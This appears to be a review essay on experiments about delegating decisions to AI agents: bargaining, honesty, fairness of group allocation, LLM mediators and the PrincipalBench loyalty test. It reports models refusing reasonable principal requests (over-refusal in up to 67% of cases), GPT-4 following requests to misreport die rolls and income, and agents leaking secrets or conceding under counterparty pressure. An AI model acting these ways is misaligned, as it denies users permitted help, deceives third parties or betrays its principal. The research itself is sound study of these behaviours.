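Past choices produced slightly more matches than written instructions, about 9.6 out of 13 compared with 9.2. But an agent that knew nothing about the person matched about 8.5, so the choices added about one and a half times as much as the instructions did. Two choices helped as much as the instructions if they came from harder pairs, which reveal more about a person than obvious decisions do.

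The instructions fell short mainly because people found them hard to write. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while those the AI wrote averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices. The gap was widest for people whose attitude to risk doesn't fit a simple rule. For instance, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to a larger but riskier one, then switch when the chances of winning each shrink in the same proportion. People without such patterns did about equally well with either method.

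People couldn't tell which method suited them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of participants chose the better one to act for them, which is not clearly better than chance. A preference for rules they can understand may also keep people from choosing the agent that suits them. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a project summary from an economics institute in Switzerland, reports that most people would let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it picked the highest average payout, but clearly fewer would use one that inferred their wishes from their earlier choices. They were also more likely to drop the second algorithm after it won them nothing, although dissatisfaction with its choices did not explain most of the difference.

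Ellis and Huang's scoring favours past choices because it rewards an agent for predicting more choices of the same kind. Someone might write "take fewer risks" because they regret past risks, but an agent that obeyed would lose points whenever they took such risks again. When agents had both past choices and written instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Setting aside an explicit instruction because of past behaviour could itself cause delegation regret, so past choices seem better suited to filling gaps in someone's instructions than to overriding them.

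### What the laboratory leaves out

The researchers set most of these tasks for the participants. The participants were not planning a real trip to Japan, and they earned 5 pence for a correct result. People planning their own holiday would have more reason to read the itinerary and would be more likely to notice that it was wrong. They would also have more to lose, so they might be more willing to step in or less willing to delegate at all.

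Some experiments also gave people better feedback than they would usually get. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every round, and quiz players soon learned whether an agent had been correct. Someone whose shopping agent buys a television seldom finds out that a better one was on sale elsewhere. Learning from an agent's record is harder when most of its errors stay hidden, so people may adjust their trust even more slowly outside the laboratory.

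The sessions were also short, from about ten minutes to a couple of hours, so they cannot show whether people who value previews at first will still read them after approving them for a month.

No agent in these experiments earned a commission or served a company that gained from a user's mistake. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of whether people can judge an agent's ability than of whether they can detect disloyalty. The agents also never faced another party who bargained back. Users who mainly want a say over their own shopping basket or inbox might give an agent quite different instructions when another person stands to lose whatever the agent wins.

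## Experiments on bargaining through an AI agent

Someone who asks an AI agent to sell their car decides how hard it should bargain and may never meet the buyer. That distance could make people greedier, but writing instructions in advance could make them think harder about what is fair. Researchers test both possibilities with games played for small sums of money, in which one person's gain can be another's loss.

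The best-known bargaining experiment is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero. In practice, proposers usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and responders usually reject offers of around 20%.

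### Whether agents make people fairer

*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) compared people who played directly with people who played through an agent. In the first of four online experiments, 197 Americans received 20 tickets in a lottery for a $30 prize and decided how many to offer. Some made the offer themselves, while others filled in a form that programmed a computer agent to make it. The agent had no discretion, so both groups faced the same choice, but people using an agent offered 7.2 tickets on average, compared with 6.4 for people acting directly.

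These figures combine results from the ultimatum game and the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. People offered 5.3 tickets in the impunity game and 8.3 in the ultimatum game, so some of their generosity came from fear of rejection. But using an agent raised offers in both games, and fear of rejection can't explain that increase. The increase was only just statistically significant by the usual test.

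In the next experiment, 198 people acted as responders and received offers of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those answering directly accepted 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had told an agent in advance which offers to accept. De Melo and colleagues count a refusal as fairness because the responder gives up tickets to uphold an even split, though the proposer might see it as hard bargaining. In the negotiation experiment, 96 people tried to sell mobile phones to a scripted buyer who conceded very little. Of those who negotiated directly, 44% reached a deal, compared with 23% of those who used an agent. Sellers who held out for fair terms risked earning nothing, because they were paid only if they reached a deal.

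The remaining experiment suggests that the agent itself was not responsible for the lower acceptance of unfair offers. Some of its 300 participants decided in advance which offers they would accept, but played without an agent. They accepted 46% of unfair offers, almost the same as people using an agent (45%) and well below people who answered on the spot (60%). De Melo and colleagues think that someone who considers every possible offer at once looks for a rule that covers them all, and an even split is an obvious one. Someone looking at a single offer of 3 tickets does not compare it with other offers.

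The same three researchers found a similar pattern with self-driving cars in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). People programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they would have at the wheel, because selfish short-term rewards stood out less when they planned ahead. The work had 1,225 participants, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that interacting with an artificial agent could also change which negotiating tactics people endorsed, often dramatically.

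### Delegation as commitment

An agent can also hold its principal to a plan. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, using a game that resembles the problem of paying to prevent climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If they collect 120 units in total, everyone keeps what they have left. If they fall short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

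If all six contribute 2 units a round, each finishes with 20. But someone who contributes nothing finishes with 40 if the other five make up the difference, which leaves those five with 16 each on average. Everyone therefore has a reason to wait and see whether the others will contribute.

The target was reached by 8 of 12 groups when people played for themselves, 13 of 15 when each player began by choosing one of five ready-made agents, and 7 of 8 when each player set an agent's rules themselves. Players could not change their agent once the game had started. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe such an agent as a commitment device, a way of binding oneself to a course of action. People playing for themselves often contributed 2 at first and cut back later, whether from temptation or from fear that others would let them down, while an agent programmed to keep contributing does not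 cut back for either reason.

These samples are small. Groups using agents succeeded 20 times out of 23 overall, but if agents made no difference, chance would still give them at least as large a lead over the comparison groups about one time in six. The comparison groups also came from an earlier experiment. Final payoffs varied more among people who used agents, and most of them said they would rather play for themselves next time.

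A larger follow-up supports only part of the case for agents. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran the game with 115 groups of four, a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of loss. People who programmed an agent contributed in more rounds than people who played for themselves, as the commitment explanation predicts. However, when players could give 0, 2 or 4 units a round, success rates were similar with and without agents. When they could also give 1 or 3, 91% of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, a significantly higher share than among groups using agents.

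Groups that used agents did not hit the target precisely. With three choices, they collected 91.8 units on average in the first game, nearly 12 more than they needed. Terrucha and colleagues then announced an unexpected second game and let people reprogram their agents. The average fell to 79.9, close to the target, but some groups fell short. Committing to an agent's program keeps people from abandoning a good plan, but it also prevents them from correcting a bad one during the game. People playing for themselves could watch the total and top it up near the end.

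Commitment doesn't necessarily make bargaining fairer. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a bargainer can make a threat believable by handing it to a delegate who is known to carry out threats. Suppose a car is worth 4,000 pounds to its seller and 6,000 to a buyer. If the buyer learns that the seller's agent cannot accept less than 5,500, the buyer is better off paying 5,500 than walking away. If the buyer's agent also cannot pay more than 4,500, there is no sale, although both people wanted one. Such a threat works only if the other side knows about it and believes it, and it is harder to believe when the owner can change the agent's limit with a text message.

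### Rules, goals and cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion from 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Many of the experiments used a standard test of honesty, in which people roll a die in private and earn 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. Over ten rolls, honest reports earn 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes earns 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

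| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a machine used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues explain this pattern by how bad people feel about cheating. Someone writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six after a one, while someone using the dial can ask for profit without specifying a lie.

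The dial may exaggerate how dishonest people were. It had seven positions, and if only the one marked for accuracy counts as honest, a person who set it at random would be honest one time in seven, or 14%, which is close to the observed figure. But between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as the dial allowed, two to three times as many as random settings would produce, so many people did want the machine to cheat.

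Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, some for a human agent and some for an AI model. People asked for at least some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, similar to the share among people who wrote rules. There was no clear sign that they asked for more cheating from the AI model than from the human agent.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, researchers recruited another 975 people to act as agents and paid them for following instructions. In the die game, these people complied with 42% of requests to cheat fully, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-4. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Both humans and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. A human assistant can act as a check on a dishonest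 principal, even when refusing costs the assistant money.

Telling the models directly that they were not permitted to misreport die rolls reduced their compliance with requests to do so more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity did. Such a specific ban is hard to apply widely because a provider would have to anticipate each kind of lie. The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much older than the models in current agents, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to what an agent would do today. The findings about how people instruct agents should stay relevant for longer.

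### Why the results point in different directions

Part of the explanation is how much each person had to specify. Participants in the ticket games entered the exact offers they would make or accept, and players in the collective-risk game chose or set rules for what to contribute. None of them could simply ask for profit. They most resemble the people in Köbis and colleagues' work who wrote rules, most of whom were honest.

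That can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote rules still cheated more than people who reported their own rolls, a result Köbis and colleagues had not expected. One difference is that cheating on a die roll takes a few cents from the researchers, while a low offer leaves less for someone who is supposed to be another participant. Another is that 95% of people were already honest when they reported for themselves, so there was little room for improvement. People who split their tickets directly gave away about a third, which left plenty of room to be more generous.

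Commitment also matters less in the die game. A player who fears that others will stop contributing may gain from an agent that keeps contributing, but the die game has no other player to rely on. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. A useful experiment would have people in the ultimatum game set their agent's goal with a dial between an even split and maximum profit. If offers fell, vague goals would be the likely cause, since the other player and the rules of the game would stay the same.

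Most people instruct current agents in ordinary language, which allows either approach. A seller who says "Get as much as you can for my car" leaves the agent to decide whether to mention a faulty gearbox, but the seller could instead say "Take no less than 5,000 pounds, and tell the buyer about the gearbox." A provider could have its agent ask about known faults before it lists the car, so a seller who wanted to hide one would have to say so. The results for rules suggest that this would discourage some sellers from cheating, but not all.

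### Who gains from delegating

Whether or not an agent is fair, people will want to know if it gets them a better deal. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could leave both sides better off, but players didn't know what the chips were worth to the others. A player might propose swapping seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two would decide privately whether to accept.

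Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model suggested a move, which the player could edit. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it. Players could decline the help on any turn, and the other players could not see whether they had used it.

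| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's share of the largest possible gain, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, proposed with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, proposed by hand | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The other 21% wanted no help. As in the experiments on single-user tasks, many people valued keeping control. One participant who chose the adviser liked that "I still have full control".

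The changes in the table are relative to an earlier experiment, in which groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain. Only access to the delegate made a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The estimated effect of the delegate also looks high, because it implies that groups with access achieved about 62% of the possible gain even though people used the delegate for only about half of their proposals. When the agents played one another in a simulation, they achieved 59.5%.

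Zhu and colleagues think that players with an adviser or coach filtered out good proposals. Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their proposals. They submitted 71% of its suggestions unchanged and edited the rest, shrinking the trade more often than enlarging it. Players with the coach changed their draft after only 30.5% of its comments. When the coach commented on whether they should accept someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time. People tended to prefer small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. The AI proposed larger trades, which created more value when someone accepted them.

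Nearly all of the delegate's advantage per trade came from turns on which nobody used it, so this filtering cannot have worked mainly through editing. When players used the adviser for a proposal that someone accepted, the trade created almost as much value as one proposed by a delegate, 3.20 compared with 3.29. The difference was larger for trades that people proposed by hand, which created 2.68 in games with an adviser and 3.11 in games with a delegate. If trades proposed by hand had created 2.68 in both, the average trade in delegate games would have been worth 2.96, barely more than the 2.94 in adviser games.

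Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the delegates' bold offers may have taught other players to trade more boldly, and that the best traders may have chosen to play by hand when the only alternative was giving up control. The model's slow responses may also have hurt players with an adviser or coach, because waiting for them took more than ten seconds of a one-minute turn.

The same doubt applies to the most striking result, that players who never used the delegate for a proposal earned 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than the people who did use it. If the delegates caused this, they helped the people they bargained with at least as much as the people they acted for. But players who ignored the adviser earned no more than people in groups without AI, even though the proposals their opponents made with its help were about as good as the delegate's. This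 suggests that some of the 21.6% difference arose because the players who never used the delegate were more skilled. The difference also fell just short of statistical significance, even before any correction.

The delegates at least showed no clear sign of exploiting people who traded without help. But everyone in a group had access to the same model, so the result is little evidence about trades in which one side has a better agent. Market trials have tested such trades. The participants were also strangers who traded for less than an hour, so they had little use for goodwill. Colleagues who bargain every month might have good reasons to prefer even swaps, which the experiment would count only as lost value.

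### How people treat someone represented by AI

Zhu and colleagues kept the AI hidden, so other players could not treat its users differently. De Melo and colleagues had already found signs that people would do so if they knew about the AI. Proposers offered 7.3 tickets to a person but 6.3 to an agent playing for a person. Responders, however, were about as likely to accept a low offer from an agent as from a person.

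Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ran a bargaining experiment with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds, with or without the third. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI" but did not see their own label. Every player was in fact human, so only the labels differed.

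In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence a round on average, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled Human. The players labelled AI were part of fewer deals and did worse in the deals they joined.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | 99.6p | 87.3p |

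These figures show how much each disadvantage matters. Multiplying the difference in earnings by the average rate of inclusion gives the part due to worse terms, and multiplying the difference in inclusion by average earnings gives the part due to exclusion:

12.3p × 0.859 + 0.047 × 93.5p = 10.6p + 4.4p = 15.0p.

Worse terms account for about 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%. In an earlier experiment with the same game, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues found that women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out. A rule that only guaranteed people represented by AI a place in the negotiation would not address the worse terms they get, which account for most of their gap.

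The gap was 11.7 pence even in deals that all three players joined. A player might agree to less than the others because the other two could always settle without them, leaving them with nothing. Agreement protects people only if they can block a deal, as Ana or Ben could when their shared agent needed the consent of both.

The unequal treatment began with the opening offers. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players labelled AI did much the same, since they didn't know how others saw them. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners, even though the supposed AIs played exactly as people do.

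Godazgar and colleagues told half the groups that the AI players acted autonomously and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0 pence with the first description and 14.8 pence with the second. They had planned to treat a change of less than 7.1 pence as too small to matter, but the 90% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 7.2 pence to an increase of 5.7, so they narrowly failed to rule out a reduction large enough to matter. A reduction of 7 pence would close nearly half the gap, so reminding people of the human behind an AI could still be worthwhile.

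Other evidence suggests that a clearer reminder might work. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that the 1,198 participants in their experiment showed much more concern for a machine partner's earnings, and returned its favours more, when they knew a person would receive the money than when they knew nobody would. Being told that a player "might have delegated" is vaguer than knowing who gets paid. An agent could open a negotiation by naming its principal and saying that any gain goes to them, though Godazgar and colleagues did not test this.

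In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues studied partners who let a language model decide for them. Godazgar and colleagues cite it as evidence that fairness, trust and cooperation can decline when a model makes a partner's decisions. So a principal who uses an agent may get a smaller share of one deal and also lose some of the counterparty's trust. The counterparty may then be less willing to pay in advance or rely on a promise.

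People may also blame agents unfairly. Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran a version of the collective-risk game with three humans and three agents in each group. In the groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought that humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Those groups included only 15 people, but if the pattern holds more widely, the person an agent acts for could get a bad reputation for a failure that other people caused.

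It isn't clear why people offer less to an AI. They may care less about it, or they may expect it to accept anything above zero. An agent that turned down poor offers could correct that expectation, but refusing would not make anyone care more about it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that agents that acted fairly could win as much cooperation as people do, but selfish or altruistic agents could not. This suggests that an agent's conduct can affect how people treat it, although ten rounds of ordinary human conduct made little difference in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment.

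The penalty could cancel the gain from using a good agent. If someone's bargaining income fell from 87.9 to 72.5 pence, their agent would have to raise it by 21% to recover the loss. In the chip game, Zhu and colleagues estimated that players who used a delegate gained about 24% more than players in groups without AI. That estimate is uncertain and includes the benefit of other players' delegates. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but an advantage of that size could largely disappear once the other side knew about the agent.

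People who bargain through an agent therefore have a reason to want it to pass as human, while their counterparties may want to know whom they are dealing with before they agree to anything. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help counterparties, but it would also disadvantage people who use an agent because they are bad at bargaining or have no time for it.

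## How groups judge a system that decides among them

A shared agent may have to decide who does which job or who gets the larger bedroom. The aggregation rules define what the agent could maximise, but they can't show whether people will accept the result as fair.

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, compared dividing housework by discussion with dividing it by algorithm. At Carnegie Mellon University, 103 people in groups of two to five imagined they shared a house and had to clean up before a party. Each group split jobs such as washing 11 dishes, mopping the floor and sorting rubbish, and then did them. Seventeen groups had up to ten minutes to divide the jobs by talking. The other 16 used Spliddit, a free website that divides rent, chores and goods by formula. Each person privately entered how much they minded each job, and the site was designed to give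 everyone an equally heavy workload by their own account.

On a 7-point scale, people rated the fairness of their own share at 6.0 after a discussion and 4.76 after using Spliddit. They also considered the division fairer for the whole group after a discussion. Their ratings were much the same once they had done the work.

Most people did not find the formula unfair. In an earlier study by Lee and Baykal, 55 people used Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for winning a game. On average, they rated the fairness of their own results 5.04 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Lee and Baykal report that 30% found their own result less than fair, but this includes people who chose the midpoint.

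These experiments predate agents built on language models. Spliddit works only with numbers and can't ask anyone what they meant by them.

### Why a fair division can feel unfair

When several people divide goods on Spliddit, each spreads 1,000 points over the items. A person's total is the number of points they gave to the items they receive, and the site looks for the division with the largest product of these totals. This is the Nash rule with everyone's fallback set to zero.

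| | Chocolate | Crisps | Popcorn | Lemonade | Biscuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 800 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben | 300 | 400 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 300 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 300 |

Ana gets the chocolate, worth 800 points to her. Ben gets the crisps and popcorn, and Cara gets the lemonade and biscuits. Each pair is worth 700 points to the person who gets it. Nobody would swap their share for anyone else's, so economists would call the division envy-free. But Ana could complain that she got one snack while the others got two, and Ben could complain that Ana got more points. About two-thirds of the 55 people in Lee and Baykal's earlier study considered an equal distribution essential to fairness, and many wanted one even when an unequal distribution matched people's preferences.

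The points also leave out people's reasons. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), groups divided real food with Spliddit. One participant wanted a particular item for her flight, and another thought she should have it as soon as he heard why. Others were willing to give way to someone who was older, was poorer or felt more strongly, but the site had no place to enter that. Some struggled to turn their feelings into numbers, and some entered misleading numbers to get what they wanted.

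People also care about being heard. One participant accepted that the division was technically fair but complained, "I never got to tell them what I want." Research on courts supports this. In Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, people considered proceedings less fair before an AI judge than before a human one, but the gap narrowed if the AI judge gave the parties a hearing. People seemed to consider human judges fairer mostly because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough. A hearing may therefore help partly by convincing people that the judge has considered their case properly.

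Finally, a choice can be a signal to the group. Volunteering to wash up shows goodwill, but that signal is lost if a formula assigns the job. In the discussions about housework, 14 of the 53 participants compromised for the others. In the food experiment, a woman who missed out on her favourite item appreciated another participant's offer of two other items, although she didn't want them.

Fourteen of the 55 people in Lee and Baykal's earlier study thought Spliddit could help in uncomfortable situations, such as having to say that a teammate had done less work.

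People's expectations of machines also depend on the task. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) compared reactions to four management decisions, some requiring mechanical skills and others human ones. *Ruled by robots* (2024) cites this work as evidence that people judge algorithms less fair at "human tasks" because algorithms seem to lack intuition. The people on a rota may consider drawing it up a human task, involving friendship and favours, even if a programmer sees it as arithmetic.

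### Explaining a result and letting people change it

Lee and colleagues tested two possible remedies with 71 people in 23 groups. Participants kept the food they divided, which cost $1 to $5 an item. They rated the fairness of the division when they first saw it, after an explanation, and after a chance to change it. The explanation described the formula and showed everyone's points in a table. Participants could then try out changes alone before discussing them as a group.

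The explanation had mixed effects. One woman thought she had received too many items and wondered whether the other person had given them up because she was a woman. The table showed her that he had wanted only certain items. Other people became less satisfied when they saw that someone had received more points. In the snack example, the table would reassure anyone who felt sorry for Ana, but it might annoy Ben.

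Explanation also led twelve people to blame any unfairness on the participants for entering the wrong points. They may sometimes have been right, but a provider that had chosen a poor formula would benefit from the same reaction.

Letting groups change the result worked better. Afterwards, all the groups considered the formula's division fair, although only 22% of them had changed it. Many people tried alternatives and found they couldn't improve on it. In the snack example, moving the popcorn from Ben to Ana would lower his total by 300 points and raise hers by 50.

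This doesn't prove that control made the difference. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, and the chance to change the result came with a conversation, which might have raised the ratings on its own. A better test would let some groups talk without changing anything and let others make changes without talking.

Visible scores also made it harder to object. In one group, someone wanted to give away their only item to a person who valued it more. A third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall, the recipient became uncomfortable, and the group left the division unchanged. Seven people found it hard to say they were unhappy because their points suggested they had done well. An agent that offers a right of appeal could still discourage people from using it by showing them a satisfaction score.

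### Who does well in a discussion

One objection to deciding by discussion is that it favours assertive people. One participant in the housework experiment took the lead early, argued that the jobs would all take about the same time, and got their "pick of tasks". A quieter participant let others choose and ended up washing the dishes, which at least seemed better than sorting the rubbish.

Lee and Baykal asked participants whether they tended to lead discussions and how much influence they had in groups. Those with more influence rated discussion much fairer to the group than Spliddit, while those with less rated the two about equally. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that discussion's higher average rating came largely from the people best able to steer it.

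Lee and Baykal's study doesn't show that quieter people got worse jobs. How much influence people had made no clear difference to how they rated their own shares, and Lee and Baykal think some of the more influential participants may have volunteered for unpopular work. But 14 people in the discussion groups took others' acceptance of a job as a sign that they were happy with it. Someone who dislikes conflict may accept a job without thinking the division is fair, so a shared agent should probably ask people privately whether they object.

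### Mediators built on language models

People can give a language model their reasons privately and in ordinary words. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used this in 2024 in the Habermas Machine, a system that collects the opinions of people who disagree and drafts a statement of their common ground. Huxley's *Habermas's Machine* reports that groups discussing British government policy compared the AI's statements with a human mediator's, and that 56% of participants chose the AI's. Outside reviewers also rated the AI's statements higher.

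That lead is modest, and it is easier to agree on a statement than on a decision such as who works on Sunday. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* argues that such systems could include more people and treat them more equally, but that this will require more theoretical, technical and empirical work. Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, found that people generally considered a GPT model's interventions in disputes more effective than those of novice human mediators. Outperforming novices is a weak test, though, and an effective mediator can still be unfair.

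*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested a model that served both sides of a sale. The 344 participants negotiated the price of a web domain in pairs. In one group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately, promised confidentiality and proposed a revised deal. The new deal replaced the old one only if both accepted, as they did in 65 of 75 pairs. These participants rated the fairness of their final agreement 5.55 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.84 in pairs without this help.

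The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals, so a more even split of the money can't explain the higher rating. The model mostly added terms about payment dates and the transfer of the domain. Yang and Nyarko explain why people might reveal more once the price is fixed. A buyer who needs the domain urgently has good reason to hide the urgency while the price is open. Afterward, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

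However, the comparison pairs weren't interviewed, so the extra attention may have raised the interviewed pairs' ratings. The instructions also told participants that they were not competing with each other for their bonuses, which removed some of the conflict a shared agent would face. Because either person could keep the original deal, the experiment can't show how people would judge an agent that imposed a decision on them.

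In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that people may like an AI mediator for benefits it doesn't provide. In two experiments, 879 participants in groups of three divided a real donation of $7,200 among charities. Each group had three five-minute discussions. The larger experiment, with 675 participants, compared discussions without AI, with a model that summarised people's views, and with a model that stepped in to prevent common problems, often by asking questions.

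| | No AI | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far people felt heard, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages written by the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance within a group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words written by the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Participants preferred having the AI, and many praised it for including everyone. Yet they felt no more heard than without it, and participation was no more equal. The scores for feeling heard were already close to the maximum, so there was little room for improvement. Still, a provider that relied on users' preferences could easily conclude that its agent made meetings more inclusive when it didn't.

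The AI also changed how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning model than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Transcripts suggest that the models repeated splits individual members had proposed, including unusual ones, and so gave them more weight. Members agreed with one another about as much as they did without AI, so they had no obvious reason to notice the change. The charity took no part in the discussions, so nobody's fairness rating could reflect its loss.

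### Higher stakes and lasting groups

The charity experiment used real money, but not the participants' own. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donation. Most groups reached almost complete agreement even without AI. Parisi and colleagues expect that an AI might help more where people have different information or conflicting interests. It might also do more harm there, because a small change in emphasis could cost one member a day's pay.

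The longest of the experiments with housework, food, the web domain and charities lasted little more than an hour. Members of a household can repay a favour next week, so they may accept an uneven result that strangers would reject. They may also grow resentful if the same person keeps getting the worst job. Lee and colleagues warn that people who learn how a formula works may start to manipulate it, which they have little chance to do in a single session.

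Lasting groups also have to decide whom the agent should put first. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) studied how agents could help professional mediators. They point out that an agent may have to choose among the values of the mediators, the parties, the institution hosting the talks and the client paying for them, and that any choice will fail somebody. A team whose employer pays for its scheduling agent has a similar problem.

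A more informative study would give agents to households or work teams for several months and let the agents decide how to split real rent or assign real shifts. Some groups could be allowed to overturn the decisions, and others only to discuss them. Researchers would need to ask each member privately about fairness and also record who got what, since a quiet member might report being satisfied while working every Sunday.

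## Tests of models that represent one person or serve several

Experiments with human participants show how people use and judge agents. To test whether agents deserve people's trust, researchers put models in situations where one way of acting is considered right and count the mistakes. Other models or simple scripts usually play the people, so a test can cover thousands of conversations and catch disloyal acts that a user would never notice.

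### Keeping secrets without refusing everything

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduced PrincipalBench, which tests whether an agent stays loyal while it talks to somebody who wants something else. Li works for Pine AI, whose agents negotiate bills and cancel subscriptions by phone, so the company has an interest in showing that an ordinary model needs extra work before it can do this job.

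Each test has three roles. The principal briefs the agent, tells it what to keep private and can send further requests. The agent deals with the counterparty in a separate conversation. The counterparty can't see the briefing, but may flatter the agent, pressure it or invent a deadline to find out what the briefing contains. Li and Shi look for six kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the agent does | Example |
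|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a private fact | Tells a buyer the seller's minimum price |
| Capitulation | Abandons the principal's position under pressure | Accepts a low offer because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | Weakens the principal's position without revealing a specific fact | Hints that the seller is in a hurry |
| Authoring | Puts a secret or a concession in writing | Drafts an advertisement that mentions the minimum price |
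| Moderation | Exposes a third party | Names the other witnesses to an incident |
| Sanity | Refuses the principal's own reasonable request | Won't summarise the principal's notes for them |

In the worked example, a woman asks $15,000 for a used car. She tells her agent not to reveal that she would accept $12,000 or that she is keen to sell. The buyer asks for her lowest price, and the agent replies, "Honestly, the seller would go as low as $12,000." The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500 in cash. The agent accepts, although this is $500 below her minimum, and adds that she seems "pretty motivated". An agent that refused to discuss anything would have avoided all these mistakes, so the test also includes requests that a good agent should grant.

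Li and Shi tested 13 models in 36 situations, each under three sets of instructions, and repeated the tests five times. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases. Of the other four, GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%.

The last three models leaked secrets in only 3% of cases, compared with 12% for the nine best models. But they over-refused, rejecting requests they should have granted, in 67% of cases, compared with 14% for the nine best. A test that only counted leaks would have ranked them at the top. The problem isn't specific to particular companies, since an earlier Qwen model was among the nine best.

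Li and Shi didn't give the same models ordinary tasks with nobody on the other side, so the models may simply be cautious about everything. The scoring is also questionable. A program searched for leaked facts, but GPT-5-mini, one of the models under test, was the main judge of whether a reply was harmful. Three judges agreed perfectly on 60 replies, but Li and Shi had chosen those replies because they were clear-cut. Two judges agreed barely more often than chance on a smaller model's borderline replies.

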